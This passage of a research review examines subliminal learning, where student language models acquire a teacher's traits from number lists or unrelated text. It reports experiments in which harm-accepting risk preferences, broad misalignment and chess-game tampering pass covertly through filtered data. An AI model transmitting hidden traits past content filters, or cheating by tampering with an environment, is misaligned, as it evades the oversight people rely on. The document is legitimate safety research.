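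It is less certain that the higher probability of the animal's name causes the shift in the numbers. Kim and Choi also gave teachers a preference by fine-tuning them on answers about favourite animals, which made the first piece of the animal's name more than a hundred times as probable inside number lists. If a more probable name automatically made certain numbers more frequent, these teachers should have shown the effect clearly. But across 144 combinations of teacher and output format, including numbers, they did not overproduce any character at any position by more than the noise threshold. The largest differences were about as big as those between teachers fine-tuned without a trait. Many shifts too small to detect individually could still add up, but teachers with a system prompt did cross the threshold, in 84 of 96 combinations for Qwen and 47 of 96 for Llama. Their numbers must be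 shifting for some reason besides the higher probability of the name.

Part of the reason seems to be the animal's size and speed. In a test of 28 animals, Qwen teachers told to love a lion or an elephant wrote more numbers of 700 and above, and those told to love a mouse or a snail wrote more below 300. Body weight and top speed together accounted for 37% of the variation in the balance between high and low numbers. The experimenters then found the internal directions that separate "huge" from "tiny" and "fast" from "slow", and held the model's activations along them at neutral values while it wrote. This halved the spread between animals, but doing the same with random directions did not. Which numbers a teacher writes most often therefore depends partly on meaning the model computes in its middle layers.

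This is still a difference in how often numbers appear, but it is not the accidental overlap of output vectors that Zur and colleagues proposed. The student may not learn from this difference, since Kim and Choi found that evening out the size of the numbers in two teachers' lists did not reduce transfer.

Hadley and Gultepe argue that accidental connections do matter, though not only those in the output layer. They added random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise should obscure connections based on meaning and create new accidental ones, which the two models would share. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Because the noise went into nearly every part of the network, the result can't show whether the softmax bottleneck in particular is responsible. It's also possible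 that any fine-tuning shifts a noisy model more easily.

The two findings are compatible if meaning causes the more visible bias towards high or low numbers, while accidental connections cause finer differences that the student picks up. The output layer has no special role in either finding.

### From the numbers back to the animal

The prompting results are the main evidence for the last step, but they test something slightly different. The prompt "You love the number 087" puts 087 in the model's input, whereas the account depends on a student becoming more likely to write "owl" because it has become more likely to write 087. A model could respond to a number in its input without using the output vectors.

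Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, found evidence of such a route. They repeated the number prompts on Llama-3.2-1B with 56 animals, and for 52 of them at least one number made the animal more probable than an empty prompt did. They then compared the instruction-tuned model with the base model Meta had trained it from. The two models' output vectors are nearly identical (a correlation of 0.979), yet the effect appeared for 18 of 20 animals in the tuned model and only 1 of 20 in the base model. Output geometry alone therefore cannot produce the effect. However, the base model may just fail to treat "you love" as an instruction. Chauhan and Shah propose next testing a prompt that merely states the number, which would help to show whether this explains the difference. It would also show how much of the rise comes from the word "love" and how much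 from the number.

They also corrected a common way of measuring entanglement. Dividing an animal's probability after the prompt by its probability before it makes rare animals look the most entangled. If a prompt brought every animal to 2%, an animal that started at 0.02% would score 100 and one that started at 1% would score 2, even though both ended up equally likely. In their data, the starting probability explained 70% of the variation in the logarithm of this ratio but only 9% of the variation in the difference between the two probabilities.

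The effect doesn't depend on one particular token either. In *Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues raised the model's preference for an animal from 1% to 93% by including an entangled number in the prompt. With the same number in Roman, Chinese and Thai form, the preference still reached 75%, 71% and 34% respectively. These forms use different tokens, so the model must be responding at least partly to the number itself.

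*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) is the most detailed test of the links. It measures several meanings of "entangled" separately in Llama-3.1-8B and the 70-billion-parameter version. For each of 18 animals, Velmurugan prompted the models with the animal and scored all 1,110 number tokens, then prompted them with each number and scored the animal. If entanglement runs both ways, the two sets of scores should agree, but their average correlation was only 0.11 in the smaller model and 0.08 in the larger. The cosine between the output vectors was also only weakly correlated with how much a number prompt raised the animal's score. That correlation was 0.19 in the smaller model, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation, and 0.11 in the larger. Averaging over so many numbers could hide a few strong pairs, but fixed output vectors explain little of the overall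 pattern.

A link between two tokens should also be visible as it develops inside the model. The logit lens can show this by applying the output layer to the hidden state after each earlier layer, as though the model had to answer at that point. In an informal experiment that used it on Llama-3.2-1B with prompts about loved animals, the animal's logit climbed steadily through the layers, but the logits of its five most entangled numbers stayed nearly flat. Number logits also tended to rise or fall together for a given animal, so the "entangled" ones were just the upper end of a common spread. A shift shared by all numbers would not change which of them a teacher writes.

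That failed search is only weak evidence against entanglement, because the logit lens can miss information that the model is already using. Velmurugan copied the hidden state at the answer position from one number prompt into another and checked which prompt the animal scores followed. Halfway through the larger model, the scores mostly followed the copied state, with a coefficient of 0.77, where 1 would mean complete control. The coefficient at the same depth in the smaller model was 0.04. The logit lens showed no clear difference between the two models. This suggests that in the larger model the number largely determines the animal scores well before the output layer can decode them, which again points to a computation in the middle of the network.

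In two small Qwen3 models, which split numbers into digits, the scores from animal prompts and from number prompts showed no sign of agreeing for whole three-digit numbers, with an average correlation of about −0.05. Averaging the score over each number's tokens gave a correlation of up to 0.23, but this came entirely from differences between one-, two- and three-digit numbers. It vanished when Velmurugan compared numbers of the same length.

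None of these prompting tests involves training a student. When Velmurugan compared the measurements with published transfer results for 16 animals, output-vector similarity had a rank correlation of 0.56 with transfer. This correlation is suggestive, but it was not statistically significant after correction for testing several predictors at once.

### Editing the output layer

Madl tested the output layer's role by changing it in the Pythia-410M students trained with the favoured word left out of the loss. Removing everything that word's output vector shared with its nearest neighbours cut the word's probability from about 0.5 to below 0.001 without harming the model's general language ability. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Dropping the 100 nearest neighbours from the training labels worked almost as well, reducing the probability from 0.49 to 0.03, while dropping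 equally common random tokens had no effect.

Entanglement in the output layer can therefore carry a preference, but the neighbours that carried it were mostly related words. For "seven", they included "eight" and "nine". For "owl", they included "eagle" and other spellings of "owl". Lists of only numbers contain none of the animal words.

In number lists with a favourite digit as the trait, the same edit removed the small rise in the student's preference, and the random edit again left it intact. This held for greedy and sampled lists, and in a small Qwen model as well as Pythia. Madl concludes that entanglement plays a real but not dominant part, and that divergence tokens may account for most of the effect. Entanglement may not play even that part for owls, because 36 of the digits' 40 nearest neighbours were other numbers, so the preference only had to pass from numbers to a number. One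 could test this by removing the overlap between "owl" and the number tokens in a student trained on an owl-loving teacher's lists, and then asking the student for its favourite animal.

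## The trait in the positions where the teacher's choice changes

Schrodi and colleagues proposed the position-based account, in which the student acquires the trait mainly from divergence tokens. These tokens occur at the rare points in a text where a bias changes the teacher's next choice. According to Velmurugan, Schrodi and colleagues also argue that neither logit leakage nor overall token entanglement is necessary for the trait to pass on.

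This kind of signal can leave the token counts unchanged. Suppose a bias turns "4" into "7" at 500 points in a dataset and "7" into "4" at 500 others. Both digits appear as often as before, but the student learns which digit follows each prefix, and 1,000 of those labels have changed.

### Two definitions of a divergence token

Blank et al., Feng et al., Liu et al., and Amjith, Hamidieh et al. (2026, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*) describe divergence tokens as the result of comparing teachers with different biases. Nief et al. instead compare the biased teacher with the default model, or with the student, which is identical to the default model until training begins.

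These comparisons select different positions. In the invented example below, the owl-loving teacher wrote the data, and each row shows the token each model would choose after the same prefix.

| Unbiased model | Owl-loving teacher | Cat-loving teacher | Do the biased teachers differ? | Does the owl-loving teacher differ from the unbiased model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | "7" | "4" | Yes | Yes |
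| "4" | "4" | "7" | Yes | No |
| "4" | "7" | "7" | No | Yes |

If an unbiased teacher would write "4" and only the cat-loving teacher has changed its choice, the owl-loving teacher's "4" still counts as a divergence token when the two biased teachers are compared. If both biased teachers have switched to "7", perhaps because both prompts mention an animal, the change shows up only in a comparison with the unbiased model.

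Changes that two biased teachers share may well matter. Amjith and colleagues trained students on number lists from a teacher that loved cats and from one that hated them. When asked what animal they loved, students of the first teacher named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the second in 39%, compared with 8% for the untrained model. Much of what the teachers passed on was therefore the topic of cats, whether they loved or hated cats. A comparison between the two teachers would miss every position where both had made the same change, and those positions may be the ones that transmit the topic. Attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if their teacher loved it and in 3% if their teacher hated it.

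### Why greedy decoding exaggerates a small bias

Greedy decoding can turn a small bias into a different label. Suppose that, after some prefix, the unbiased model gives "4" a probability of 41% and "7" 40%. If the bias swaps these probabilities, the greedy label changes from "4" to "7".

The changed label also pushes the student in the right direction. This follows from the definition of greedy decoding and the gradient of the loss, and is a piece of reasoning, not an experimental result. Let $q$ be the unbiased model's probabilities after a prefix and $p$ the biased teacher's. Let $a$ be the unbiased model's top token and $b$ the biased teacher's, and suppose that they differ and that neither model has a tie for first place. Then $p_b > p_a$ and $q_a > q_b$, so

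$$\frac{p_b}{p_a} > 1 > \frac{q_b}{q_a}$$

The biased teacher's odds of $b$ over $a$ are always higher than the unbiased model's, which are the odds the student starts with. Training on the label $b$ pushes the logit of $b$ up by $1-q_b$ and the logit of $a$ down by $q_a$, so the logit of $b$ rises relative to that of $a$ by $1-q_b+q_a$, which is positive. In the example, the pushes are +0.60 on "7" and −0.41 on "4", and both move the student's odds towards the teacher's.

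If the biased teacher and the unbiased model choose the same token, the label does not distinguish them. The student may still learn something from that label, such as how to format a list, but a control student trained on the unbiased model's label would learn it too.

The argument guarantees the direction of the push but not its size. The teacher's odds of "7" over "4" are only 1.025, while the loss keeps falling as the student's odds grow without limit. The guarantee also covers only the odds between the two top tokens. Suppose the bias lowers "4" from 50% to 25% and "7" from 40% to 30%, and spreads the rest over other digits. The odds of "7" over "4" have risen, as the label implies, but the teacher's probability of "7" has fallen, and training on the label raises the student's. The student also uses the same weights after every prefix, so pushes on the logits after other prefixes can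 strengthen or cancel this one.

If a bias multiplies the odds of "7" over "4" by 1.1, it changes the choice from "4" to "7" only where "4" was more probable by less than 10%. Lists of supposedly random numbers should contain many such near-ties. A small bias will therefore change choices mostly where the unbiased model had almost no preference, and those places need not have anything to do with owls.

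Given the same prompt, two greedy teachers write identical lists up to the first divergence token. After that, they are continuing different lists, so they may write different numbers even where both would choose the same token given the same prefix. One early change can therefore alter the token counts for the rest of a list.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) provides an unusually clean version of this comparison. The experimenters fine-tuned one teacher to prefer pictures of a particular animal and a control teacher to have no such preference. Both teachers then counted shapes in the same images and wrote numbers from a range that depended on the count. The experimenters kept an image only if both answers were valid, so the two datasets differed only in the numbers. Teachers passed on their preferences with both greedy and random decoding,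 though the strength of the effect varied with the decoding method, the model and the animal. With greedy decoding, every difference between the two datasets must have begun at a position where the teachers' top choices differed.

Divergence tokens are a less natural unit for randomly sampled data. Suppose a bias lowers "4" from 90% to 60% and raises "7" from 10% to 40%. The top token is still "4", so this is not a divergence token. But a random draw from that position provides, on average, more than a thousand times as much evidence about which teacher wrote it as a draw from the 41–40 near-tie. The positions where the top choice changes may often be those where the probabilities change most, though the definition does not guarantee this. Liu and colleagues found that a few tokens account for most of the difference in log probability between biased and neutral prompts.

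### Leaving divergence tokens out of the loss

The main evidence for the account comes from masking. The student still gets the teacher's full text as input, but the training loss skips the divergence tokens. If those tokens transmit the trait, masking them should prevent the transfer, and training on them alone should be enough to cause it.

Schrodi and colleagues ran both tests on number lists. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, training only on divergence tokens preserved the transfer, and masking them weakened it. Other papers differ on how much masking weakened it. Amjith and colleagues say it "mostly removes" the transfer, while Nief and colleagues say it eliminates it. The difference matters because any transfer that remains after masking must be carried by something other than those tokens.

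Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, repeated the masking test on ordinary prose with a more consequential trait. They used 22 short scenarios to fine-tune one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid them. Both teachers then answered the same reasoning and knowledge questions, all unrelated to safety, and the experimenters kept only the correct answers. They tested the students, the smaller models Qwen2.5-7B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, on workplace scenarios in which a model must choose between pursuing its assigned goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm.

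A token counted as a divergence token if the teacher that wrote it ranked it first and the other teacher, given the same prefix, ranked a different token first. About 2% of tokens met this condition, far less than Schrodi and colleagues had reported for number lists. Tang and Yen suggest the share is lower because a worked solution leaves a teacher fewer free choices than a list of numbers does.

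Skipping 2% of the labels also reduces the training data slightly, so Tang and Yen trained control students with the same number of other positions masked at random. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each student avoided the harmful action.

| Student | Masked positions | Trained on the harm-avoiding teacher | Trained on the harm-accepting teacher | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
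| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence tokens | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence tokens | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |

Masking the divergence tokens, only 2% of the labels, reduced the gap by 64% in Granite and 28% in Qwen compared with random masking. Accuracy on unseen science questions did not fall significantly. But in Qwen, nearly all of the reduction came from the student of the harm-avoiding teacher.

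Most of the gap remained in Qwen, and about a third remained in Granite. Part of the remaining gap may come from the prose itself, since a cautious teacher might explain chemistry in a recognisably different way without using safety vocabulary. Another part may come from smaller shifts in probability. The teachers wrote up to four answers to the same question, presumably by random sampling, so the labels at the other positions could still reflect differences that did not change the top choice.

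The divergence tokens look innocuous. None of the 40 most frequent ones from either teacher refers to harm or safety, and many are punctuation marks or words like "the" and "is". The same word is often a divergence token in one place and not in another. "How" was a divergence token in 35% of its uses by the harm-accepting teacher and in none of its uses by the harm-avoiding teacher. Tang and Yen conclude that the signal belongs to particular occurrences of a word, which fits a position-based account.

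However, their own counts show why masking can't separate that account from one based on token frequency. "The" made up 3.9% of the harm-avoiding teacher's tokens and 3.3% of the harm-accepting teacher's, an excess of about 17%. It was a divergence token 11,987 times in the first teacher's answers but only 454 times in the second's, and removing those labels reduces the excess to about 8%. Masking therefore makes the two sets of labels more alike in their token frequencies as well as in the choices made at particular positions. To separate the two accounts, a test has to keep the counts and destroy the order, which is the purpose of shuffling the numbers.

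In a further experiment, students trained on paraphrased answers still differed in the expected direction, so paraphrasing had not removed the signal. When Qwen2.5-7B did the paraphrasing, 63% of the words from the harm-accepting teacher's divergence positions were divergence tokens again in the new text, as were 66% of those from the other teacher's. For words chosen at random, the figures were 6% and 12%.

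The comparison matched words by spelling and not by place, so it is weaker evidence that the divergence tokens survive than it looks. Tang and Yen also tested the same words at positions where the teachers had agreed, and 38% and 55% of these matched divergence tokens in the paraphrase. For 41% and 20% of that sample, the word had no second occurrence, so they substituted random words. If the substitutes behaved like other random words, the true figures for the same words are about 60% and 65%, almost as high as for the divergence tokens. The teachers evidently still disagree over certain words after paraphrasing, but the test gives no reason to think that the exact occurrence matters.

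*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* (2026) also found that masking worked, this time with multiple-choice questions. "Positional bias" there means a preference for a particular answer letter, such as "B", and doesn't refer to positions in the teacher's text. The preference passed on in seven of eight models, with shifts ranging from less than 0.2 percentage points to about 10. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking divergence tokens cut the shift to a quarter of its original size, and the remaining shift was too small to distinguish from noise. Token entanglement predicted which letters would transfer most strongly in the same model. The two accounts may therefore describe different parts of one process, in which divergence tokens provide the training signal and links between tokens influence how strongly the student responds to it.

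### Choosing text rich in divergence tokens

If divergence tokens carry the trait, text with more of them should pass it on more strongly. An informal experiment tested this with paraphrases of ordinary instruction-following data. The teacher was a version of Llama-3.1-8B that earlier fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful or malicious answers. It reworded about 50,000 existing answers while preserving their content, and another language model removed any paraphrases that seemed misaligned. Students trained on 10,000 of the rest gave misaligned answers to 5.50% of open-ended test questions, up from 0.32% before training.

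The experimenters then selected the 10,000 paraphrases with the most divergence tokens, which they defined by comparing the teacher with the unbiased model. Students trained on this selection gave misaligned answers 7.09% of the time.

The increase is in the predicted direction but is weak evidence. The test had nine questions with 100 answers each, so the difference is about 14 answers out of 900, or 1.4 standard errors even if every answer is treated as independent. The selection may also have favoured paraphrases in which traces of the teacher's misalignment were easier to see. The filter kept anything that scored at least 78 out of 100 for alignment, and within that range a paraphrase that departs more often from the unbiased model's wording could also be slightly worse advice. Repeating the selection on number lists would avoid that problem.

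### From a changed digit to an owl

The main objection to the account is that it locates the signal without explaining its effect. Blank and colleagues argue that neither divergence tokens nor token entanglement explains how training transfers the signal from the teacher to the student. Nief and colleagues also consider it an open question why training on mismatched digits should encode a trait in the weights.

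The derivation for greedy data has the same gap, since it applies equally to any bias. It shows that a label of "7" moves the student towards the owl-loving teacher's odds after one prefix, but an otter-loving teacher might also have written "7" there.

Many changed labels together can identify the teacher, just as many small shifts in token frequency can. If each animal prompt changed the choice at its own random 100 of 1,000 near-ties, any two prompts would share only about ten changes. But the student could lower its loss without identifying the teacher, by learning a hundred exceptions about which digit follows which prefix.

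The preference passes on only if the weight changes that reproduce those hundred choices also make "owl" more likely in reply to a question that contains none of the prefixes. The masking results don't explain why they would. One possible reason is that all the changed choices have a common cause inside the teacher, and training reproduces this cause in the student more readily than it teaches a hundred separate exceptions.

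## The trait as one direction inside the model

Blank and colleagues propose that this common cause is a single steering vector. They use the term "steering-vector distillation" for the process that copies this vector into the student.

The account explains in three steps how numbers could pass on a preference:

1. The owl instruction acts on the teacher much like a fixed vector added to its activations, whatever the prompt.
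2. Some effects of that vector follow from its meaning, such as more talk of owls. Others are accidents of the model's weights, such as a slightly higher probability of "7" after certain prefixes. The filter removes the talk of owls but leaves the altered digits.
3. The student lowers its loss by reproducing the altered digits, and it does so by learning the vector that caused them. The vector's other effects come with it, so the student answers "owl" when asked for its favourite animal.

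The accidental effects depend on the weights, so a student built on a different model should learn little from them. Hadley and Gultepe found that random noise in the shared weights strengthens transfer, which also fits this explanation because noise should create more accidental effects.

### Comparing the teacher's and student's vectors

Let $h_0$ be the untrained model's activations at some layer, and $h_S$ the trained student's. Let $x$ be a number prompt, $s_{\text{trait}}$ the system prompt about owls and $s_{\text{neutral}}$ a neutral system prompt. Averaging over many number prompts gives the two vectors:

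$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_0(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_S(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

The teacher vector is the average change that the owl prompt makes to the untrained model. The student vector is the average change that training makes, with no owl prompt in either model. To compare them, Blank and colleagues measure activations at the marker that opens the model's reply, just before the first number. They then compute the cosine similarity,

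$$\cos(v_{\text{teacher}}, v_{\text{student}}) = \frac{v_{\text{teacher}} \cdot v_{\text{student}}}{\lVert v_{\text{teacher}}\rVert\,\lVert v_{\text{student}}\rVert}$$

and average it over all layers.

For every trait tested, the cosine rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps. For control students, which trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers, it stayed at about 0.1. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so training on any number lists seems to move the model slightly in the trait directions. The control is therefore a better baseline than zero.

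The similarity could still come from something all the biased prompts share, such as telling the model to love something. To remove any shared part, Blank and colleagues subtracted the average across traits from each vector. Each student's vector still had a high cosine similarity with its own teacher's vector, and the similarity was typically near zero with the vectors of teachers with other traits.

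### Adding and removing the vectors

A high cosine shows that the student has learned the vector, but not that the vector causes its preference. Blank and colleagues tested this by adding and removing each vector. Deleting everything along the student vector might push the activations outside their normal range, so they replaced the student's component in that direction with the untrained model's:

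$$h_S' = h_S + \big[(h_0 - h_S)\cdot u\big]\,u, \qquad u = \frac{v_{\text{student}}}{\lVert v_{\text{student}}\rVert}$$

This intervention reverses the change that training made along one direction and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. For the teacher, the researchers intervened while it was writing the number lists, then trained new students on those lists. They also repeated the tests with a Qwen teacher that had learned to prefer cats from 400 questions and answers instead of a system prompt.

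| Test | Prompted teacher | Fine-tuned teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Add the student vector to the untrained model as it answers | The trait appears significantly more often | 58% of the student's preference appears |
| Remove the student vector from the student as it answers | Over half of the trait behaviour disappears | Over 80% of the preference disappears |
| Add the teacher vector to the untrained model as it writes the lists | New students acquire the trait | New students acquire half of the preference |
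| Remove the teacher vector from the biased teacher as it writes the lists | New students acquire almost none of the trait | New students do not acquire the preference |

The fine-tuned teacher had a much weaker effect to begin with. Its students named cats in 19.2% of answers, while students of the prompted teacher did so in 67.7% on average, up from 2.0% before training.

Removing the teacher vector gives the most convincing result, because the lists no longer pass on the trait even though the biased prompt is still in place. The main removal tests also used the vectors at their measured strength. The addition tests are easier to pass, because the experimenters chose the layer and strength separately for each one. In Qwen, they added the teacher vector at three times its measured length, which shows that enough of the vector works, but not that the shift produced by the prompt would be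 enough.

In Qwen, adding the student's vector to the untrained model does not produce the student's full preference for cats, and removing it from the student leaves some of the preference behind. Blank and colleagues therefore don't claim that steering-vector distillation fully explains subliminal learning. The rest of the preference could come from other directions, or from changes that vary with the prompt and so disappear when averaged.

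They also use the student's behaviour to argue against token entanglement. If training had only made the word "cat" more probable, the student should sometimes give it as its least favourite animal, but it never does. Amjith and colleagues found the same in a different model, where students of a cat-loving teacher named a cat as an animal they hate in 0% of answers.

Amjith and colleagues tested the vector on pictures. Their model, Qwen3-VL, uses the same language network for text and images. The students trained only on number lists, but training still moved the model's activations for unrelated pictures, such as clouds, towards those for pictures of the teacher's favourite thing. If the student adds one constant vector to every token, a vector measured on text should reproduce this shift.

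Adding the text-derived vector to the untrained model produced 211% of the student's shift, partly because training had changed text tokens more than image tokens. The experimenters also split the student's change into the constant vector and the part that varies from token to token. They then measured what share of the ten photos closest to each unrelated picture showed the student's animal. That share rose by 6.2 percentage points in the students and by 7.7 points with the constant vector alone, while the varying part lowered it by 1.1 points.

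When a cat photo fades into an owl photo, an owl student recognises the owl earlier than students whose teachers preferred other animals. Subtracting the constant vector from the image tokens removed 40% of this bias, while subtracting a random vector of the same length removed 10%. The vector's direction therefore mattered, not just its length, though more than half of the bias remained.

The direction in the student also seems to represent more than the animal's name. For 19 students whose teachers hated an animal or colour, Amjith and colleagues searched 12,688 English words for the one most strongly represented in the weights that training had added. The top word was "disgusting" for all 19, but not for any of the students whose teachers loved an animal or colour. So the students of the cat-hating teacher had learned some of its attitude, even though they often named cats as an animal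 they loved.

### Where in the network the shift appears

A system prompt affects every layer, so it is hard to trace a vector from teacher to student. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) instead biased the teacher by adding a single trained vector to a chosen block of layers. They then trained students on the teacher's number lists and measured the cosine similarity between the teacher's vector and the change in the student's activations at each layer.

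The student's change most resembled the vector near the layers where the experimenters had steered the teacher. When they started the steered block deeper in the network, the similarity peaked deeper in the student too. When they subtracted the vector from the teacher instead of adding it, the student generally shifted in the opposite direction. These patterns held across four models, although the students were trained only on numbers and nothing in the training specified a layer.

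The shift was also about as strong for everyday questions, such as how to defrost a freezer, as for number prompts or questions about favourite animals. The shift on everyday questions would be unexpected if the student had only memorised how to continue number lists.

Morgulis and Hewitt then tried to recover the teacher's vector from the lists alone. Like Chen and colleagues, they trained a single vector in a frozen model, but they also trained its strength and the range of layers it acted on. In Qwen, the cosine similarity between the recovered and original vectors was 0.80 for owls and 0.49 for tigers. It was 0.97 for a vector that made the teacher write "AI is superior to humans", but only 0.16 for one about the end of the world. Vectors trained on unsteered lists had similarities near zero.

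However, in preliminary experiments the same method failed on lists from teachers with a system prompt. This is a problem for the strictest version of the account, in which a prompt acts as one fixed vector. It matters less for the version that Blank and colleagues tested. They measured a separate vector at each layer, while the recovery method looks for the same vector throughout a block of layers. A prompt may shift each layer in a consistent direction that differs from one layer to the next.

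### Why the numbers contain the vector

This account requires the vector to change which numbers the teacher writes. Blank and colleagues checked this by measuring how well the untrained Qwen model predicted a cat-loving teacher's number lists. Giving the model the cat prompt lowered its loss by 0.141 per token. Without the prompt, adding the teacher vector at the marker that opens the reply lowered the loss by 0.045, about a third as much. The vector therefore affects the numbers, but adding it at this one marker doesn't account for most of the prompt's effect.

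The student must also be able to learn the vector from those numbers. For greedy data, we can show this without an experiment if the vector is short enough for the logits to respond to it linearly. At a divergence token, the unbiased model writes $a$ and the biased teacher writes $b$, so the teacher's odds of $b$ over $a$ are always higher than the unbiased model's. If the vector $v$ adds $s_i$ to the logit of token $i$, then $s_b > s_a$.

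Compare a student that trains on the label $b$ with a control student that trains on $a$. The pushes on their activations differ by $J^\top(e_b - e_a)$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activations. Since $s = Jv$, the inner product of this difference with $v$ is $s_b - s_a$. Every divergence token therefore pushes the student towards $v$ relative to the control.

This also helps answer the objection that an otter-loving teacher might have written the same digit. A single label "7" pushes the student towards any vector that raises "7" relative to "4" at that point, perhaps including the otter vector. But every divergence token in the owl-loving teacher's lists pushes the student towards the owl vector. Some of those tokens push it towards an unrelated vector and others push it away, so these pushes should largely cancel.

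The same holds on average for random sampling. The vector shifts probability towards the tokens whose logits it raises most, which raises the average $s_i$ of the tokens the teacher writes. This increase is again the inner product between $v$ and the extra push on the student.

Larger pushes in other directions could still outweigh this one. Blank and colleagues measured the push over 1,024 prompts and found a small but consistent component along the teacher vector. The optimiser may affect whether training amplifies that component.

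### Vectors with no meaning

This argument applies even if the vector has no meaning, so a student should also learn a random one. Blank and colleagues tested this by replacing the system prompt with a steering vector. Three vectors were random, and three were picked at random from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large set of learned directions. The rest had an intended meaning, including happiness, pirate speech and Shakespearean English. Each steered teacher wrote 100,000 number lists for its students.

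The students learned every vector, including the random ones, with the cosine between the steering vector and the student's change passing 0.5 within 1,000 steps. The students also became better at predicting what the steered teacher would write, both in new number lists and in ordinary text they had never trained on. But their behaviour changed in a recognisable way only when the vector had a strong meaning. The students learned the vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang but did not pick up the styles, which those vectors produced in less than 20% of the teacher's own replies.

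This is good evidence for treating the vector and the trait as separate. It suggests that even when a trait fails to transfer, the student may have learned a vector that has little effect on the answers the experimenters examined.

Dubiński and colleagues found a similar contrast with a more complex behaviour. They used a steering vector to make a Qwen3.6-27B teacher cheat in a chess environment where a model can win only by tampering with the game. They then trained students on the teacher's number lists, with its probabilities as soft labels. These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers steered with random vectors.

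### Which traits transfer

If the student acquires a trait by learning the teacher vector, traits should transfer only when that vector can produce them. Blank and colleagues tested this with preferences for 16 animals. For each animal, they measured how often the untrained model named it when they added the teacher vector, and how often a student named it after training on the matching number lists.

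In Qwen, the two rates had a correlation of 0.752. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made the model name the animal, and none of those preferences transferred. The peacock vector worked well, but students had not learned the preference after two passes through the data. After ten passes, they named the peacock about as often as the steered model did. Steering also predicted transfer in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. In those tests, the experimenters required the steered model to name the animal as its least favourite less than 10% of the time, to rule out steering so strong that the model named the animal regardless of the question.

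Tang and colleagues gave 102 copies of Pythia-160M a preference for dogs, varying the fine-tuning settings so that some teachers became more biased than others. From each teacher they extracted a vector and measured its steerability, meaning how far the vector raised the untrained model's probability of answering "dog". Steerability had a rank correlation of 0.796 with how much of the preference the teacher passed on. The test is useful because it predicts this before any student is trained, but Tang and colleagues question what the correlation shows.

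The teacher's probability of answering "dog" predicted transfer even better, with a correlation of 0.859. Once Tang and colleagues controlled for this probability, the correlation between steerability and transfer fell to −0.10, which they could not distinguish from zero. Adding steerability to the prediction explained only 0.3 percentage points more of the variation. In this experiment, steerability seems to be mostly an indirect measure of how biased the teacher is.

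Part of the difficulty is that both measures were near their maximum for many teachers. Sixty teachers gave "dog" a probability above 0.99, but their students' probabilities ranged from 0.04 to 0.97. For 53 of those 60, the steering effect was also within 5% of its maximum. Neither measure could separate these teachers well, although the teacher's preference still did somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.51 compared with 0.39 for the steering effect.

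Controlling for the teacher's preference could also hide a real mechanism. If a stronger vector both makes the teacher more biased and passes on more of the trait, teachers with the same bias will tend to have similar vectors, and steerability will explain little of the remaining variation in transfer. The vector could therefore still play a part despite this result. But a correlation between steering and transfer is weak evidence for the account, because a general measure of bias would correlate with transfer too. The tests that add and remove the vectors are more informative.

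The comparison is also indirect, since Tang and colleagues varied the strength of one preference and Blank and colleagues varied the animal. Among 16 animals, a more likely confounder is how readily the untrained model names each one. An animal it seldom mentions might be hard to bring out by steering or training, whatever the mechanism.

### Traits that may need more than one vector

An animal preference is simple enough for a system prompt to produce. Dubiński and colleagues asked whether one vector could also account for the skills their students had learned: predicting the outputs of a small random neural network and counting letters. They trained a vector directly on each task, choosing the best layer, and compared it with the students.

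| Test | Steering vector | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Random network, familiar type of input (variance explained) | 39% | 38% |
| Random network, inputs shifted by 0.5 | 11% | 29% |
| Letter counting, counts of 0 to 10 (accuracy) | 48.8% | 59.8% |
| Letter counting, counts of 11 to 15 | 0.0% | 11.1% |

The letter-counting student here is the best one, trained with LoRA only on the attention layers, as was its teacher. For the random network, the steering vector matched the student on familiar inputs but did much worse on new ones. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that steering-vector distillation may explain some subliminal learning, but that students can acquire traits that a steering vector cannot reproduce.

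However, their vector was more limited than the ones Blank and colleagues used. It acted in one layer and only on the last token of the prompt, so a separate vector for each layer might have done better. The teachers had also learned their skills from tens of thousands of examples, which gives less reason to expect a constant shift than a sentence about owls does. But a single vector may be able to produce a conditional rule, since one of the teachers that passed on the rule of answering in French after a female name was itself a steered model.

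Blank and colleagues report a clearer exception in much smaller networks. Cloud and colleagues had shown that a simple image classifier trained on a teacher's outputs unrelated to digits can recognise handwritten digits with over 50% accuracy. When Blank and colleagues let the student change only its bias terms, which add a constant vector at each layer, its accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected by chance. A student can therefore learn hidden information from unrelated outputs without a steering vector, even if language models mostly use one.

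### Frequencies, positions and the vector

The vector account describes what the student learns, while the frequency-based and position-based accounts describe which feature of the data the student learns it from. Either of these can be true alongside the vector account, and the same vector can produce evidence for both.

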